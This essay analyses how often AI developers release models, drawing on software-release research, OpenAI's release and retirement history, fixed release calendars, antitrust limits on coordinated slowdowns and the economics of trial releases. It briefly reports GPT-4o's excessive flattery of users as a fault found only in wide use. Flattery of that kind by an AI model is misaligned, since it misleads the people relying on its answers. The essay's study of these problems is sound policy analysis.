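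Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes the part about GPT-2, arguing that its gradual release was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. The model's release in four stages in 2019 supports him. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, objects to the lesson OpenAI drew. He warns against concluding that the company was foolish merely because it looked silly afterwards, since a precaution can be sensible even if the danger turns out to be small.

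By 2026, OpenAI was putting more weight on slowing down. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and had put its largest planned training run on hold while it strengthened its safeguards. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI said it wanted the world to be able to act together, including by slowing frontier development when needed. This is compatible with its 2023 position that it would change its plans if the harms of deployment began to outweigh the benefits. But one of the events behind the August pause, the break-in at Hugging Face, happened during a test, so no release schedule, however gradual, would have prevented it.

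### What would show that it works

OpenAI's argument combines several claims, and one of them can be true while another is false.

Use can reveal faults that tests miss, as it did with GPT-4o's flattery, but this example does not show that everyone had to have the model for the fault to be found. A developer could find out how much exposure is necessary by recording where each serious fault was first noticed and how many people were using the model by then. If most faults appeared in a canary group, wide release would have taught the developer little.

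The lessons also have to carry over to the next model, and OpenAI calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. They have to come early enough to influence its training, too. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, and a week of public use can hardly have influenced how OpenAI trained the second model.

The claim that releasing often surprises people less depends on each release being a small jump. When OpenAI brought GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT on 23 November, the model scored 71.7 per cent on an internal test of image understanding, compared with 47.4 per cent for GPT-6, according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場* (2026). The version number rose by only 0.2, so it is a poor guide to how much any one skill changed. To test the claim fairly, researchers could ask forecasters to predict each new model's abilities before its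 release, then check whether the predictions are more accurate when releases are closer together.

Whether institutions adapt is harder to judge. In June 2026, the White House ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable and Mythos over national security concerns, and OpenAI later agreed to delay GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI did not believe "this kind of government access process" should become the long-term default. The government reacted within weeks, but it was improvising. A rule, test or emergency procedure that was ready before the next such model would be better evidence of adaptation.

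Releasing in steps lets institutions start preparing earlier, but it may also shorten the time they have. Suppose a developer will finish a powerful system in month 12. If the developer releases weaker versions from month 1, a regulator can practise on them for 11 months. If revenue and competition from those releases bring the powerful system forward to month 9, the regulator gets eight months of practice but must be ready three months sooner. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that deployment could accelerate "an unsafe race".

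### Batch size

Software engineers have another reason to release in small steps. They call the set of changes in one release a batch. If each change has a 2 per cent chance of being faulty, a release with one change is faulty 2 per cent of the time. A release with 30 independent changes is faulty with probability:

1 − 0.98^30 ≈ 45 per cent

Releasing changes in small batches doesn't reduce the total number of faults. At 0.02 faults per change, 30 changes contain 30 × 0.02 = 0.6 faults on average, whether they are released separately or together.

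Small releases make faults easier to reverse. When a release with only one change causes a problem, the engineers know what to reverse. If the release has 30 changes, they can search for the fault by repeatedly testing half of the remaining suspects, which takes up to five rounds to find a single fault. They can also reverse the whole batch, but then users lose about 29 good changes along with the bad one.

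Faults caused by a combination of changes, as GPT-4o's flattery seems to have been, are harder to trace. Thirty changes contain 435 possible pairs. If the company releases them one at a time, a fault caused by two of them appears when the second ships, so the engineers know one of the two changes responsible.

Small batches are worthwhile only if releasing is cheap. Suppose a team finishes one change a day and releases them *n* at a time. Each release costs *F*, and each day that a finished change waits costs *h*. On average a change waits (*n* − 1)/2 days, so:

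cost per change = *F*/*n* + *h*(*n* − 1)/2

This is lowest when *n* = √(2*F*/*h*). The best batch is ten changes if a release costs as much as 50 days of waiting, and four if automation reduces the cost to 8 days.

Customers who have to retest their products bear part of *F*, and the developer may not count that part. If the developer's own share is 8 and the customers' share is 42, the developer will prefer to release every four days, although releasing every ten days would be better when both shares are counted.

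This account applies only partly to AI models. A developer can change filters and instructions one at a time, but a new model is one large batch, even if it comes out a week after the last, because training sets all its parameters together. If the new model has a problem, the developer usually can't undo the training decision that caused it without training again.

### What happened when Firefox sped up

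In 2011, Mozilla moved Firefox from major releases about a year apart to a new version every six weeks. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the change on crash rates, how long the browser ran before it crashed, and the proportion of bugs reported after release. Users of the rapid releases did not encounter significantly more bugs, and Mozilla fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after starting.

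The researchers compared one browser before and after a change, with no similar browser that kept the old schedule. Other changes at Mozilla in those two years could explain some of the differences. In a 2015 follow-up study, the researchers found that developers had passed some of the harder bugs on to later versions.

Releasing more often also did not get finished fixes to users sooner. *The Impact of Switching to a Rapid Release Cycle on the Integration Delay of Addressed Issues* (Da Costa, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) examined 72,114 reports of Firefox bugs and requested improvements. Finished work took a median of 50 days longer to appear in a rapid release than in a traditional one. One reason was that Mozilla had previously shipped many fixes in minor updates between the major versions. Under the new system, Mozilla released a version every six weeks, but a change normally spent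 at least 12 weeks in successive test versions before it reached users.

Surveys cover many more teams but are worse at separating cause from effect. DORA, a research programme at Google, asks people who work in software how often their teams release and how often a change causes a failure. Its 2024 figures are below.

| How often the group released | Changes that caused a failure |
|---|---|
| Whenever it wanted, often several times a day | 5% |
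| Between once a day and once a week | 20% |
| Between once a week and once a month | 10% |
| Between once a month and once in six months | 40% |

The fastest group was the most stable and the slowest the least, but of the two middle groups, the slower was more stable. The respondents reported their own figures. Skill and good automated tests may also make a team both fast and stable, so the table can't show that a slow team would have fewer failures if it released more often. DORA's 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people found that greater use of AI tools went with faster delivery but less stability.

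### How often AI companies release

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, its Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no later model had led for much more than three months. The median lead since February 2024 was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

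That interval is for the whole industry, but it partly reflects OpenAI's own. Of the 17 models that set a new record between February 2024 and June 2026, 12 came from OpenAI. The record passed from one company to another only nine times, and the other times an OpenAI model overtook an older OpenAI model.

OpenAI has shortened the time between its model releases. The median gap was 27 weeks for the series GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5, and eight weeks from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or eleven without GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. The release dates come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a list kept by volunteers, and match OpenAI's release pages for the major launches from July to September 2026.

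A shorter interval between releases matters most for harms that are slow to appear. If a harm takes twelve weeks of use to appear, three newer releases will typically be out by then at a four-week interval, and six at a two-week interval.

| What is counted | Period | Typical interval | Newer releases after 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leading models | March 2023 to August 2025 | 27 weeks | 0.4 |
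| OpenAI's leading models | August 2025 to November 2026 | 8 weeks | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's Opus models | November 2025 to July 2026 | 9 weeks | 1.3 |
| Record-setting models, any company | February 2024 to June 2026 | 7 weeks | 1.7 |
| Days with a release by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | January to July 2026 | 1.8 weeks | 6.7 |

(The intervals are medians, except for the average in the last row.)

The company's own interval matters to a developer trying to correct its product, while the last row matters to a regulator trying to keep up with all three companies. The count is higher if it includes a developer's smaller models. In the twelve weeks between the release of GPT-6 Astra and 26 November 2026, OpenAI released seven newer language models, one of which, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the direct successor.

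A harm that appears in week twelve is therefore hard to trace to one version. Someone who moved to each new version will have used two or three by then, and any of them may have contributed. The newer versions may also share the fault if OpenAI trained them in a similar way before anyone noticed it.

The pace had not slowed by November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Gemini 4 Carbon on another index within days of Google opening it to ordinary customers.

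### What frequent change costs customers

A company that has built a product on OpenAI's API can keep using a dated version of a model until OpenAI shuts it down, so it doesn't have to change models every eight weeks. How often it must retest therefore depends more on retirements than on releases, but OpenAI is also retiring models sooner after release. GPT-4 was available through the API for 43 months. GPT-4o will have been available for 32 months when it closes in January 2027, and GPT-5 for 16 months when it closes in December 2026. GPT-5.2-Codex was available for seven months.

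OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but warns that previews may close after as little as two weeks. It can act faster for safety or legal reasons. Yet on 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without giving a reason in its list.

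The recommended replacement can also change while a customer is preparing to move. In June, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 in December. A reply in *Clarification needed*, a thread on its developer forum, shows GPT-5.5 as the recommended replacement, but by November OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. A customer who had already tested GPT-5.5 could still move to it, though it would probably be shut down sooner than GPT-6.1 Sol. The thread began because a developer wasn't sure whether the general name "gpt-5-mini" would still work after the dated version was shut down. Another forum post, *Deprecation notice*, needed a correction to say that one model was staying.

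People who use ChatGPT have less control. OpenAI is removing GPT-5.6 from the app on 23 December, five and a half months after its release. The company said it would generally retire models "two generations back" to free computing capacity, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). Some users objected that the newer models wrote worse or were no use for security research. Unhappy users are the most likely to post, so these complaints don't show how common the problem is. OpenAI kept GPT-6 in ChatGPT's menu when it released GPT-6.2, so people can at least compare those two.

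A developer that keeps old models available for longer can reduce this burden without releasing less often. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, promised in 2025 that generally available models would last at least a year. Longer guarantees cost money because every old model takes up computers that could run a newer one.

### Steps too small to notice

A series of acceptable updates can add up to an unacceptable change. Suppose a company accepts any new version that fails a safety test at most one percentage point more often than the last. After ten updates, the model could fail ten points more often, even though every version met this rule. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was already too sycophantic, but it looked acceptable compared with the April version.

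Dangerous abilities can also grow in small steps. Between August 2025 and June 2026, seven models in turn set a new record on Epoch AI's index, raising the top score by 12.5 points, more than it had risen in the 18 months after GPT-4. The largest single step was 3.2 points, which is about the margin of error in one model's score. Someone who compared each model only with the one before it might never have seen a jump large enough to justify stopping.

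The remedy is to also compare each new version with a fixed reference, such as the model from a year earlier. The developer can store the old model's answers to a standard set of conversations, but for new tests it has to keep the old model running internally after customers lose access.

### Less time to test and more pressure on rivals

When releases are eight weeks apart, a ten-week test of one model cannot finish before the next model is due. Smaller releases leave less to test, as software engineers point out, but this helps less with a new AI model than with ordinary software because a new model is always a large batch of changes. An AI developer with enough staff and computers can test several models at once, but it then has to start testing the next model before it knows how people are using the current one. It therefore loses some of the learning that was supposed to justify frequent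 releases.

Frequent releases may also push rivals to hurry. Bloomberg noted that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that OpenAI advertised a better score than Anthropic's strongest Fable model. A race could explain the quick succession of records, but so could several companies improving steadily without reacting to each other. A developer can argue that its rivals would build these models anyway, and that secret progress would leave the public less prepared. That argument is more convincing from a company following its rivals than from one that has set most of the records.

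OpenAI also answers that it will become more careful as the danger grows. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compares this to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A company gives up little when it makes such a promise, and OpenAI's 2023 post did not say what level of harm would lead it to slow its releases.

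OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is some evidence that it meant the promise. It paused training, accepted delays, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But this had a small effect on how often it released models. GPT-6 Astra followed GPT-5.6 after eight weeks, the usual interval, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed nearly eleven weeks later. In between, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra.

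## Fixed release dates

With a fixed release calendar, the developer sets its release dates in advance. Whatever is ready ships on the date, and the rest waits for the next one. OpenAI's leading models came out about eight weeks apart in 2026, but not on dates that customers knew in advance.

### How a release calendar works

*Time-Based Release Management in Free/Open Source (FOSS) Projects* (Fitzgerald and Michlmayr, 2011) describes how large open-source projects release on fixed dates. The project announces the release date well ahead, along with an earlier cut-off. At the cut-off, members judge whether each new feature is stable enough. They remove any feature that isn't, and its developers can try again for the next release.

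A testing period follows, during which the project allows fewer and fewer changes. During a feature freeze, developers stop adding features and spend their time fixing bugs. A string freeze locks the wording of menus and error messages so translators can finish. Under a code freeze, developers need permission for any change, even a bug fix.

Finished work has to wait under this system. If *T* is the time between cut-offs, a change finished at a random moment waits *T*/2 on average for the next one. It then waits through the testing period, *F*, so:

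average wait = *T*/2 + *F*

A change that misses the cut-off, even by a day, reaches users *T* later than if it had made it.

| Interval | Testing period | Average wait | Extra wait after a missed cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1 week | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 13 weeks | 4 weeks | 10.5 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 26 weeks | 6 weeks | 19 weeks | 26 weeks |

The formula also explains the long waits under Firefox's six-week cycle. A finished change spent at least 12 weeks in test versions, and the six-week interval added only three weeks on average, so the average wait was at least 15 weeks.

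### Why a longer interval tempts teams to rush

Suppose a team's feature is nearly ready at the cut-off. If the feature is worth *v* a week, missing the date costs *v* × *T*. If the team squeezes it in unfinished, there is a probability *q* of a serious fault that costs *L*. Squeezing it in pays when:

*v* × *T* > *q* × *L*

Suppose a feature is worth £20,000 a week and, if rushed, has a 10 per cent chance of causing a £2 million fault. The expected damage is £200,000, so rushing is worthwhile only if releases are more than ten weeks apart. The team should wait if releases are monthly, because rushing would gain only £80,000, but it should rush if they are 26 weeks apart, because it would gain £520,000.

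The team deciding whether to rush a release may not be held responsible for all the damage a fault causes. If it expects to be held responsible for only a quarter of the damage, rushing looks worthwhile whenever releases are more than two and a half weeks apart.

Michlmayr (2016), a former leader of Debian, a project that assembles a version of Linux, compares rushing code into a release to running for a train. A passenger who knows that another train will leave soon, and on time, has no reason to run. Leaving on time matters as much as leaving soon. If developers doubt a deadline, they keep adding code, which delays the release and confirms their doubt.

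The people in charge of a release are also tempted to hold it back for another feature. GitLab (2016), which makes tools for programmers, found it difficult to keep to fixed release dates when it first adopted them. It warns that this temptation grows with the time between releases.

Very short release intervals can leave little time for development. If a team releases every eight weeks, needs six of them for testing, and can't develop and test at the same time, it has two weeks left for new work. Fitzgerald and Michlmayr suggest that developers may then attempt only what fits into one interval.

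### What software projects found

Most projects that adopted fixed release dates had previously released each version once it had the features they wanted. Fitzgerald and Michlmayr interviewed people from 20 open-source projects and found growing frustration with this approach. There was always another feature to add or fault to fix, until the release manager gave up waiting and called for a release, often without warning. Developers then hurried to get their changes in, producing what one Linux developer called "a thundering herd of patches". A developer of GNOME, a desktop for Linux, recalled working hard for six months towards "a deadline which is constantly moving away from you".

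Companies that built products on this software suffered too. Novell couldn't predict when version 2.0 of the office suite OpenOffice would be ready, so it shipped a product based on code from three months before the release and fixed the bugs itself. Debian announced version 3.1 for December 2003 but released it in June 2005, by which time the previous version did not run on modern hardware.

Michlmayr, Fitzgerald and Stol (2015), in *Why and how should open source projects adopt time-based releases?*, recommend fixed release dates based on interviews at seven projects. Developers on projects with fixed dates could plan for themselves, practised the release process regularly, and were easier to persuade to remove a feature that wasn't working. GNOME says it uses a six-month cycle for a similar reason, to keep one or two late features from delaying everything else.

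This is good evidence of the problems with releasing whenever a version seemed ready, but weaker evidence that fixed release dates produce better software. The seven projects in the 2011 study were chosen because they had adopted fixed dates or were doing so, which leaves out any that tried them and gave them up. The study relied on interviews and did not compare fault rates before and after the change.

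Free Software Magazine's *Debian adopts time-based releases* raised the opposite worry, that fixed dates pressure developers into shipping unstable packages or leaving out the latest version. Leaving out the latest version is how fixed dates are supposed to work, but shipping an unstable package means someone ignored the cut-off.

Ubuntu has kept to its April and October releases for two decades, except in 2006, when its makers moved the April release to June to finish more work. The next one still came out in October. Every fourth release has long-term support, with five years of free security updates instead of nine months. An office that can't retest its software twice a year can stay on that version and skip the next three.

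Microsoft has released most of its security updates on the second Tuesday of each month since 2003, so companies with thousands of Windows machines can have staff ready to test and install them. A fix finished at a random time waits about 15 days on average for the next date, and an attacker who knows the flaw can use it in the meantime. Microsoft therefore releases some fixes early. On July 6, 2021, a week before the regular date, it began releasing a fix for a flaw in Windows' printing software after attack code had become public.

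### The case for an AI calendar

In July 2026, the writer Grant Harvey proposed that AI companies release new models quarterly or twice a year. The proposal was his personal opinion, and no developer had adopted it.

A good argument for fixed release dates is that they let others plan ahead. If a bank that uses a model to answer customers' questions knows a year ahead when new models will come out, it can reserve staff for retesting, as companies do for Microsoft's updates. Outside evaluators could reserve people and computers, and a government that wanted to examine models before release would know when to have its experts available.

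Competitors might also feel less pressure. Today a company that sees a rival launch a better model doesn't know how many customers it will lose before it can respond, or whether another launch will follow next week. If all the leading developers kept to known dates, a company could tell its investors that it would release its own model in March, and the investors would know that the rival wouldn't release anything else before then.

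AI models don't fit a calendar as well as Linux does, however. Fitzgerald and Michlmayr give four conditions for using one:

- the project finishes enough new work in each interval
- distributing a release is cheap
- the release doesn't depend on any particular function
- the software consists of separate parts, so that the project can remove a faulty one.

A new AI model meets the first two. The third is doubtful, because companies sell a new model on what it does better than the last. The fourth is the main difficulty. If tests show that a model gives too much help with hacking, the developer can't remove that ability and ship the rest. It can add filters or hold back a function, but if those don't work, the whole model has to wait. If the model misses the cut-off, the company is without its main product for the quarter, so it is much more tempted to include the model anyway than it would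 be with one feature of a desktop.

Fixed release dates work better for the parts of a product around the model than for the model itself. A developer could add tools, connections to other programs and changes to the app on set dates, and leave out any that failed their tests.

Longer intervals would also bring back large batches. If progress continued at the same speed, releasing quarterly instead of every eight weeks, OpenAI's recent interval, would make each step between its leading models about 1.6 times as large. Releasing twice a year would make each step more than three times as large. Customers would have fewer changes to prepare for, but each would be harder to predict from the last.

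No leading AI developer appears to have publicly endorsed or rejected fixed release dates. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development on 12 September 2026. That is a different commitment, because a company can develop more slowly and still launch without warning, or keep fixed release dates while developing as fast as it can. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not endorse slowing.

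### Raising the training limit in regular steps

A proposal called rolling thresholds would apply a fixed schedule to training rather than to release. A government would cap the size of training runs and raise the cap at regular intervals, for example by a factor of three each year. Researchers could then study models of one size and build tests for them before anyone trained the next size up. Most companies would start training as soon as the cap rose, so they would also test and release at about the same time. Each would have a fixed period for testing and would gain little by cutting it short.

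One objection is that the cap could rise smoothly instead. Tripling in a year means rising by about 10 per cent a month or 2 per cent a week. With smaller jumps, tests built for the last model would be more likely to work on the next, and developers wouldn't all have to train at once. The fixed testing period could stay. But a model would begin to fall behind the permitted size soon after its training started, so developers would have a reason to hurry. Evaluators would also lose the chance to compare rival models side by side.

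Either version limits computing power, which is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. A developer that finds a better training method can build a more capable model under the same cap. The proposal also needs a government that can check what companies train, whereas a company can adopt its own release calendar at any time.

### When a date cuts testing short

The most serious objection to fixed dates is that a company may keep the date even when test results warrant a delay, or shorten the tests to meet it. Press reports from 2024 and 2025 describe OpenAI shortening tests in this way.

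In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressure to rush a new testing procedure for GPT-4o to meet a May launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and the testing took a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the team responsible for the tests told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete them, but that they were rethinking their approach.

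The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its most powerful models from months to days. Some testers had less than a week for o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and was confident in its methods.

Both reports relied largely on people the newspapers didn't name. A shorter test also isn't always worse, since a program may do in an hour what took a person a week. But one person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. Automation speeds up tests that someone has already thought of, but it helps less with discoveries like that.

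Neither launch was part of a regular calendar. OpenAI had chosen each date separately, so its staff had no known next date to aim for if they missed one. These cases are therefore evidence against dates that a company won't move, but they are weaker evidence about a calendar on which the next date is four weeks away.

A shared calendar could also leave less time for testing. Suppose three developers each finish a model every 13 weeks, and an outside institute needs four weeks to test each one. If the models arrive at different times, one team can test all three in 12 weeks. If all three arrive four weeks before a common release date, the institute needs three teams, which will have little to do for the other nine weeks. With only one team, each model gets about nine days. Staggered release dates would solve this, but the developers could no longer launch together, and each would want to go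 first.

Urgent repairs need an exception to fixed dates, like the one Microsoft makes. If someone publishes a jailbreak in the second week of a quarter, the developer can't leave its filter unchanged for 11 more weeks. GitLab advises releasing patches when they are ready. An AI developer's exception should cover corrections to filters and instructions, and a return to an earlier model, but not new abilities. Otherwise a company could present any launch it wanted to rush as an urgent repair.

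### "No earlier than" and "no later than"

How much harm a fixed release date does depends on what the developer has promised. Suppose it has announced a model for 1 March, and on 20 February it finds a serious fault that it can't repair until 15 March.

| Promise | What happens to the faulty model | What customers know |
|---|---|---|
| No later than 1 March | The developer releases it or breaks its promise | The latest date |
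| 1 March, or else 1 September | It waits six months | The exact possible dates |
| No earlier than 1 March | It waits two weeks | The earliest date |

The third promise gives the developer the least reason to rush. In the earlier example, a two-week delay would cost the team £40,000, well below the £200,000 of expected damage from shipping the feature unfinished. Under a strict six-month calendar, the same fault would cost the team £520,000 in lost time.

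Some software projects already set a cutoff date for additions but let the release date depend on when the software is ready. Debian announces in advance when it will freeze its code, but how soon the release follows depends on how fast developers fix the faults, according to Michlmayr. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, accept new features for two weeks, then publish test versions, typically seven or eight, until the software is ready.

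A "no earlier than" date is less useful than a fixed one to a customer who has to book staff. The developer could make up for this by promising, for instance, to name the exact day at least two weeks ahead, once the model has passed its tests. The release may also be repeatedly delayed. Debian's freezes are more than two years apart, and Michlmayr thinks this is too long for the release process to become routine.

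For a repair, a "no later than" date is better, because users remain exposed until the repair arrives. The convention of publishing a security flaw after 90 days gives the software's maker such a deadline. An AI developer could reasonably set an earliest date for releasing a new capability and a latest date for fixing a known fault.

### Whether rivals may agree on dates

Much of the benefit for competitors depends on several companies keeping to a calendar, and in the United States an agreement to do so might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds "per se", without considering the reasons for them, including agreements between competitors to limit output.

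Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development might fall into this category, because direct competitors would be agreeing on when to bring products to market. A shared release calendar is milder, since the companies would keep developing, but each would still have to withhold a finished product from customers until an agreed day.

A safety motive might not protect the agreement in court. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. Felstead notes that a court might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic, but that a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages. He also points out that the features that make a pause effective, such as firm commitments and penalties for cheating,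 are evidence of an agreement. The same features in a release calendar would also be evidence of an agreement.

European law carries a similar risk. Loupia recalls that the European Union fined carmakers for agreeing to limit their emissions technology. In that case, decided in 2021, the companies had agreed not to compete to do better than the law required, which made their cars worse for the public. An agreement to allow more time for safety tests has a better purpose, but it would also restrict competition over a new technology.

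On 18 September, within a week of the September statements, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in an American court, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs allege that the companies coordinated largely in public, through an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the other leaders' replies that day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Public statements of support can lead to a lawsuit even though they are weaker evidence of an agreement than a signed contract.

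The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, 2026). That decision doesn't settle whether anyone broke the law.

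*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect established companies from new competitors. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division thought existing law already allowed some cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern.

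Companies may not have the same freedom to coordinate release dates. The two agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, but Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that this statement doesn't necessarily cover coordination on when to release products. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, similarly says that companies that invest jointly in safety research while each sets its own timetable are in a much better position than companies that agree to slow down together.

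Felstead describes a middle course for pauses, in which each company signs a separate contract with the same outside auditor. If companies used this approach for a release calendar, the auditor might require four weeks of testing before any release without setting a common date. Felstead considers these contracts easier to defend than a direct agreement between companies but still risky, because one company's obligations could depend on another's results.

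A law that set the dates would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring. A single developer can also publish its own calendar without consulting anyone. Its customers and evaluators would get most of the benefit, but rivals could launch between its dates, and the developer would have to decide each time whether to wait.

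## When waiting pays, and how competition shortens the wait

A developer that chooses its own release dates has to decide whether waiting is worth delaying the benefits of release. Even without rivals, that depends on how likely a serious flaw is, how much damage it would do, and whether a short trial would reveal it.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose a new product brings benefits of 10 a month for 12 months. There is a 5 per cent chance that it has a flaw, which would do damage of 600 if everyone had the product. The expected value of releasing it to everyone immediately is:

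12 × 10 − 0.05 × 600 = 90

The developer could instead give the product to 1 per cent of users for a month. This trial brings benefits of 0.1 and expected damage of 0.3. If it always reveals the flaw, the developer cancels a flawed product and releases a sound one to everyone for the other 11 months. The expected value is then:

0.1 − 0.3 + 0.95 × 110 = 104.3

The trial is worth 14.3 more than immediate release, even though 19 times out of 20 it only delays a sound product.

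The example assumes that people benefit from the product even if it has the flaw, that damage is proportional to the number of people who get the product, and that the developer ends the release for good if it finds the flaw. If the developer could repair the flaw and try again, the trial would be worth more. The example also assumes that withdrawing the product after a full release would prevent none of the damage. If a quick rollback would prevent most of it, there would be less reason for a trial.

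A real trial may miss the flaw. If it reveals the flaw with probability *d*, its value is:

80.1 + 24.2 × *d*

A trial with no chance of catching a flaw would be worth 80.1, which is 9.9 less than immediate release, because 99 per cent of users would wait a month for no benefit. There is a 5 per cent chance of a flaw, and catching it avoids 594 in damage but gives up 110 in benefits, a net gain of 484. The trial is therefore worthwhile only if *d* is above about 0.41.

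Whether a small trial can reach 0.41 depends on how the chance of finding the flaw grows with the number of users.

| Assumption | Chance that a 1% trial finds the flaw | Value of the trial |
|---|---|---|
| The chance equals the share of users | 1% | 80.3 |
| The chance equals the square root of that share | 10% | 82.5 |
| The flaw harms 1 in 50,000 of 10 million users a day, and one in ten reports it | 99.8% | 104.2 |

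*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that the chance equals the share. The square root is one case of a formula in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026). The last row uses the fault from the earlier rollout example. A small trial is therefore well suited to a flaw that shows up among 100,000 people within weeks, but poorly suited to harm that appears only after months or only when everyone has the product.

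Lengthening the trial doesn't necessarily help. If each month has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the flaw, a one-month trial is worth 92.2, but a two-month trial is worth 88.7, which is less than having no trial.

These figures count everyone's losses, but the developer may not. If it expects to bear less than about 52 per cent of the damage, it is better off skipping even a perfect trial. It will also skip the trial if it believes the chance of a flaw is below about 2 per cent. Guerreiro and colleagues find both problems in a more general model, where developers release too widely because they ignore harm to others and are more optimistic than the rest of society. In the square-root case, a developer that values the information twice as much, relative to the cost of each extra user, runs a trial four times as large.

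They cite Project Glasswing as a trial of this kind, although its partners were mainly testing their own software rather than the model.

### Why a more productive technology may call for more patience

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) shows that a technology's greater usefulness can be a reason to release it later when the damage from a disaster is large and hard to undo.

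They imagine an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, such as widespread misuse. If it does, every sector using the technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. (Their example is schools that can't remove chatbots after learning that the chatbots harm students.) The damage grows with the technology's capabilities.

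Slow adoption lets society learn about a technology's risks before committing to it. In one numerical example, the initial chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20 per cent, and a disaster that does happen takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40. As the estimated risk falls, the technology spreads from the sectors where it could do the least damage to those where it could do the most.

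The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, the best plan takes about 40 years to bring it to every sector. If the new one improves by 3.8 per cent, the best plan takes almost 60 years.

The reason is that permanent damage grows along with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 per cent a year, so a permanent yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of:

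1/(0.04 − growth rate)

The loss is worth about 71 at 2.6 per cent growth and 500 at 3.8 per cent. The future benefits also become more valuable, but a short delay gives up only a small part of them, whereas a disaster could permanently turn them into losses.

Under the formula, the safest sectors adopt the faster technology after about 9 years, compared with 18 for the slower one, because the old technology falls behind sooner. Only the more dangerous sectors wait longer for the faster technology than for the slower one.

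The 40 and 60 years also depend heavily on the discount rate. At 6 per cent instead of 4, the same formula gives about 24 years for the faster technology to reach every sector and about 31 for the slower one, which reverses the order. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster growth justifies faster adoption when the damage is smaller than the technology's output. Their result is therefore a reason not to assume that a better technology should be released faster, but it doesn't establish that it should be released more slowly. It also concerns decades of adoption across an economy, so the figures can't be used to time a model update.

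The main objection to their account of learning is that society learns nothing by waiting if harms appear only in use. They assume that society learns at the same speed however many people use the technology, arguing that many misuses become apparent without wide adoption. Gans calls this "lab learning".

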